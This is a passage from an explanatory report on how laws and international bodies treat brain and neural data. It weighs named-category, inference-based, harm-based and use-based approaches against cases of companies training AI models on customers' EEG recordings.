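Some customers can act without waiting for a regulator. Depending on where they live, they can sue in Washington State, complain to Canada's privacy commissioner or bring a protection action in Chile, where the filing deadline is 30 days.

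### The Senate inquiry into Meta's glasses

US senators responded more visibly to a similar dispute a few weeks earlier. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*, two Democratic senators opened an investigation into allegations that Meta's smart glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without their consent, and that Meta trains AI models on the data.

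In both cases, people wear a device for one purpose and a company may use the resulting data for another. The main difference is whom the device records. A headband records only its wearer, who at least had a chance to read a privacy policy, even if the policy left out AI training. Smart glasses can also record bystanders, who have accepted no policy and may not know that the glasses are recording.

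The possible harm from being filmed by a stranger's glasses is also easier to understand than the harm from an unlabelled EEG recording, which depends on what someone can infer from it, now or in future. Meta is also far better known than Interaxon. These differences may help explain why the glasses attracted a Senate inquiry first, although three senators had already asked the FTC to investigate brain data in April 2025.

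The Meta inquiry shows that some senators think AI training on data from wearables is worth investigating, but it doesn't establish that Meta broke the law. Democrats were in the minority when it began, and minority senators can question a company and publicise its answers but generally can't issue subpoenas on their own.

### Plans for the next Congress

Democrats will take control of both the House and the Senate on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue. None of the ten subject categories in the 24 November version is specifically about brain data or wearables, but two, on AI companies and on platforms and privacy, could include either. The newest entries concern the chipmaker Nvidia, after its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

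Brain data will therefore compete for attention with much larger political disputes. But the issue has a supporter in Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the MIND Act as the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. If she becomes chair, she could hold a hearing on neurotechnology without waiting for Congress to pass the bill.

A committee with subpoena power could demand records that would settle many of the open questions, such as which recordings a company used, when training began and whether anyone at the company objected. Emotiv would be easier to reach because it is based in San Francisco. Interaxon is in Toronto, where a congressional subpoena is hard to enforce, so the committee would probably have to rely on Interaxon's cooperation or on records held in the United States.

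## Whether brain data needs its own legal category

Most of the US states that have passed laws on brain data so far added neural data to a list of sensitive data. Critics argue that companies can learn about people's minds without measuring their brains, and that the same recording can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. They would regulate uses, harms or inferences instead. But such rules could fail to cover the training of a brain foundation model, because a company can train one without drawing any conclusion about a particular customer.

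Two cases show how the proposals differ. In one, a company trains a sleep model on customers' EEG, as in the headband example. In the other, a smartwatch estimates its wearer's mood from heart rate, without measuring the brain.

### The case for naming brain data

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, a co-founder of the Neurorights Foundation, is the best-known advocate of special legal protection for brain data. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue in *Mental privacy* that neurotechnology is eroding the boundary between mental activity and data. They write that implants can translate neural signals into speech or intended movement, that brain scanners can decode mental imagery, and that consumer devices worn on the scalp can infer attention, emotion, inner language and sexual orientation.

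People can't choose what to leave out of a brain recording, as they can with a diary, and they can't know what future software will find in it. Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, called neurodata "windows into the cognitive, emotional, and psychological fabric of the human being", according to Digital Watch's *Main Topic 2*. She wants the law to treat it as a special category with the highest level of protection.

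*Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) argues that legislatures should write specific rules for neural information, as they did for genetic information. This precedent helps answer the objection that other data can reveal the same things as neural data. Lawmakers protected genetic tests even though a family's medical history can also reveal a person's risk of disease.

A named category is also easy to apply. A headband maker knows before it sells any devices that the law covers its recordings, and customers don't have to prove that anyone harmed them or inferred anything about them.

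The scientific case for a separate legal category is weaker for headbands than for implants and scanners. Foundation models have had only modest success at recognising imagined movements from Muse recordings, which falls far short of reading inner speech. Lawmakers can reasonably act before the technology improves, but results from implants are weak evidence of what a four-electrode headband can reveal today.

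Jared Genser, the Neurorights Foundation's outside general counsel, would protect both neural data and the inferences companies draw from it. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* reports him saying that the United Nations was converging on this approach. Nougrères's position supports his claim, but a report that the UN Secretary-General's office presented in October 2026 fits it less well. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), that report calls for a ban on coercive and abusive applications, which would restrict how brain data is used. The report also warns that courts could one day use signals from a gaming headset or wellness device as evidence against the wearer.

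Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) also recommends classifying neural data and the inferences drawn from it as highly sensitive, but argues that a label isn't enough. It suggests limiting the power of employers and providers of essential services to demand neural data, and giving people a way to challenge what AI infers about their mental state. It warns against treating brain data mainly as property. If people can sell their recordings like any other asset, an employer or insurer could require the recordings as a condition of a job or a policy.

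A named category with an opt-in rule works well for the sleep model because the company would have to ask before training, as long as the definition isn't limited to data used for identification, as it is in Colorado's law. The rule doesn't help the person wearing the watch. Genser's proposal doesn't help them either, because the watch collects no neural data from which to draw inferences.

### Solove's objection

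Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, agrees that neural data needs protection but considers this far from enough to protect mental privacy. He criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system. He also argues that because mind and body are closely connected, data about the body supports inferences about mental activity too. Even a perfect definition of neural data would therefore leave much of the mind unprotected.

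Later in October, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) extended the argument to all personal data. Its main example is the US retailer Target, which used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. None of those products is sensitive by itself. Solove also cites research that used people's Facebook likes to infer their race with 95% accuracy, their political party with 85% and their drug use with 65%.

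The figure for drug use is weak evidence, since a coin toss would be right half the time if users and non-users were equally common. The other two are stronger evidence. The three figures show that ordinary data can reveal facts that privacy laws class as sensitive, but they don't show that software can follow someone's changing thoughts or moods.

Solove thinks such inferences undermine privacy law in two ways. People can't meaningfully consent to sharing information if they don't know what a company will infer from it. And if almost any data can reveal something sensitive, lawmakers have no workable way to separate sensitive data from the rest.

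Solove's earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), proposes a general alternative in which privacy law focuses on harm and risk, with protections in proportion to the danger that a particular collection, use or transfer of data creates. This approach handles the watch sensibly, since a maker that showed the mood estimates only to the wearer would have light duties, while one that sold them to insurers would have heavy ones.

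Solove's approach is harder to apply to the sleep model. Training inside the company causes no obvious injury, which is also the main weakness of an FTC unfairness case. But someone could still steal the recordings, a buyer could acquire them with the business, or the company could later use the model to look for signs of illness. The company would usually assess these risks first, and it has a commercial reason to call them low. A regulator reviewing that assessment would have to estimate the danger of uses that nobody has chosen yet.

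Existing laws contain tests of this kind, including California's risk assessments and Canada's rule on appropriate purposes, alongside duties to inform people or get their consent. For AI training, that combination seems safer than assessing harm alone. Solove is right that customers who agreed to let their data train a general-purpose model couldn't foresee everything it might infer. But if Interaxon had asked for consent, its customers would at least have learned that the model existed and had a chance to refuse.

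### Rules based on use

In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), José Muñoz of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center argues that regulating neurodata according to its use would protect both basic researchers and the people whose data they use. Legal definitions of neurodata differ from state to state, which makes it harder for laboratories to collect and share recordings.

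A university studying how the sleeping brain stores memories may hold much the same EEG data as a company that sells headbands. If the law required new consent for every new analysis, the university might have to abandon old recordings from volunteers it could no longer trace, unless it was exempt. Connecticut's privacy law exempts universities, while Colorado's can cover private ones.

Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi in his case against Emotiv, begins with that case. He objects that Emotiv's policy let it share recordings with third parties for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. The judgment partly fits a use-based approach, because the court took its consent rule from a general research statute. But the court also relied on the constitution's protection of brain activity, so supporters of a named legal category for brain data can cite the case too.

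It is difficult to decide which uses count as research. Emotiv defended keeping customers' recordings by saying it was for research. Hanley and colleagues report that the company also used a public hospital archive, which shows that recordings an institution shares for science can end up in a commercial product. A law that exempted anything a company called research would protect almost nobody in the headband example. A stricter exemption could require independent ethics review or published results. Most university projects could meet such a requirement more easily than a company with a secret model.

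A use-based law could cover both cases if it defined research carefully. It could require permission to train commercial models on recordings of people's bodies or brains, and set separate limits on inferring mood. Its weakness is that lawmakers would have to identify the risky uses in advance or give a regulator the power to add new ones.

### Industry's objections

Companies have criticised neural data laws as both too broad and too narrow. TechNet's warning in California about mouse movements has some merit, because a law that covered every trace of nervous system activity would also apply brain data rules to keyboards and game controllers.

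Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) argue in *Beyond neural data* that singling out neural data holds back innovation and leaves loopholes. Camila Pintarelli is a state attorney in São Paulo, and Thomas Oxley is chief executive of the brain implant company Synchron. Their article represents the consensus view of a World Economic Forum council on neurotechnology. They point out that heart-rate variability can indicate stress and eye-tracking reveals attention and mental effort. Products such as Apple's Vision Pro headset already combine several sensors, which makes it harder to separate neural from non-neural data.

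Synchron stands to benefit from this argument, because a law aimed at neural data would apply to its implants but not to many watches and headsets. But Solove, who is outside the industry, makes much the same point about bodily data, and the examples are sound.

Pintarelli and Oxley want the law to protect people from harmful inferences about their mental and health states, whatever the data source. To avoid uncertainty, they would have regulators publish specific criteria for when collecting data counts as making such an inference. Their rule would cover the watch directly but, depending on those criteria, might not cover the sleep model until someone used it to draw conclusions about people. California's right to limit has a similar gap. An inference-based law would need to cover developing the tools as well as using them.

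A rule on inferences would also be hard to limit. An online shop might infer from late-night purchases that a customer is anxious, and a music service might infer someone's mood from a playlist. If the law covered every such inference, it would reach far more businesses than any neural data law does. If it covered only harmful ones, regulators would face the same questions about harm as under Solove's approach.

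| Approach | EEG used to train a sleep model | Watch that infers mood from heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Name neural data as sensitive, with opt-in consent | The company must ask before training | No protection |
| Protect inferences about mental and health states from any source | Possibly no protection until someone uses the model to assess people | The rule applies if the inference could harm the wearer |
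| Match duties to harm and risk | Depends on how regulators judge future uses of the model | Light duties for a private mood diary, heavy ones if the maker sells the results |
| Restrict particular uses | The company must ask if the law lists commercial AI training and no research exemption applies | The rule applies if the law lists mood inference |

Lawmakers could combine these approaches. An opt-in rule for brain recordings would cover the sleep model, and limits on inferring people's mental states would cover the watch. The exemption for basic research could then depend on what a laboratory does with the recordings.

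### What international bodies recommend

Three international documents from 2025 and 2026 offer governments advice on brain data. None of them binds companies.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation covers both neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, including heart-rate variability and skin conductance, according to a brochure by UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the UK. It therefore reaches both the headband and the watch. The brochure describes several measures for governments that bear on consent and reuse:

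- Policies should protect both kinds of data, for example by requiring "explicit opt-in or a legal basis" before anyone collects, processes or shares it, except in life-threatening emergencies.
- Consumer devices that include neurotechnology should have simple opt-out features.
- Manufacturers should have incentives to make privacy-preserving technology the default.
- Employers should not use workers' data for purposes the workers haven't agreed to.

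The "or" in the first measure makes it much weaker. A government could follow that advice and still let companies train on brain data without asking for consent, as long as the law supplied another legal basis. The brochure's summary also doesn't single out AI training.

UNESCO's recommendation urges governments to ban using neurotechnology for marketing during sleep and using neural data in recommender systems to manipulate people, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. The article, by lawyers at Covington, suggests that the recommendation could be a starting point for binding laws or support enforcement under existing ones. It notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

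The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its paper on neurodata governance in October 2026, including a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. LaCasse reports that the firms generally classified their data as physiological, non-physiological, inferred or ancillary (such as device metadata). OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki said a "one-size-fits-all approach" was unlikely to work because companies collect and use these data in different ways. She wanted rules that took account of a product's context, purpose and risks.

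This puts the OECD closer to the use-based side. But it also recommends that governments clarify how the law classifies neurodata, which most of the firms wanted too. The paper recommends settling which companies are controllers and which are processors (businesses that handle data on a controller's behalf), and proposes common standards and secure ways to share data. Michelakaki said that governance becomes harder as data moves between companies and is used for different purposes, and that AI was adding to the legal uncertainty.

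The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission. Its September 2026 statement, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, uses the term "neuro-AI infrastructures" for the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that turn brain recordings into AI products. The group argues that governing these systems is a different problem from protecting each person's data and requires action across many areas of regulation.

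ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) says the group's statement responds to the way companies and researchers can combine neurodata and reuse it to develop AI models in different contexts. The group is especially worried about systems that continuously monitor people and adapt to them, since these could influence how those people think. It acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed, and says regulation should be proportionate to what the technology can do now and might plausibly do later.

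### What would have changed for the headband customer

All three documents appeared after the training in the headband example had begun, which was too late to help the customer. Similar rules could have helped if governments had adopted them earlier.

UNESCO's opt-in option would have made the biggest difference. In California, the company would have needed the customer's agreement in advance, whether or not it intended to infer anything about them. The change would have been even larger in US states with no neural data law, and for companies too small to fall under Colorado's. A government that chose the "legal basis" option might have changed nothing. An opt-out button would have done little for customers who didn't know about the training, but a default setting that kept recordings out of AI development would have protected them anyway.

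The clearer classification that the OECD called for could have settled whether Colorado's identification limit applies to neural data, or whether ordinary sleep EEG counts as health data in the EU. Clearer roles would matter more for a business partner that received the headband company's recordings or model than for the company itself, which is plainly the controller.

The European group's approach would matter most after training. A law that treated the model as part of the regulated system could require the company to record which data it used and account for later uses, even if the customer had deleted the original recordings. It could also give regulators a clearer basis for deciding what should happen to the model.

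Better definitions alone would not have revealed the training. Genser was struck that the 16 firms in the OECD study reported dealing with medical device regulators, while almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. LaCasse reports that the UK's data protection regulator now aims to open its consultation on neurodata guidance in early 2027. Earlier contact with such regulators might have prompted headband makers to mention AI training in their privacy policies. The general privacy laws of Colorado, California and the EU already required this of the companies they covered.
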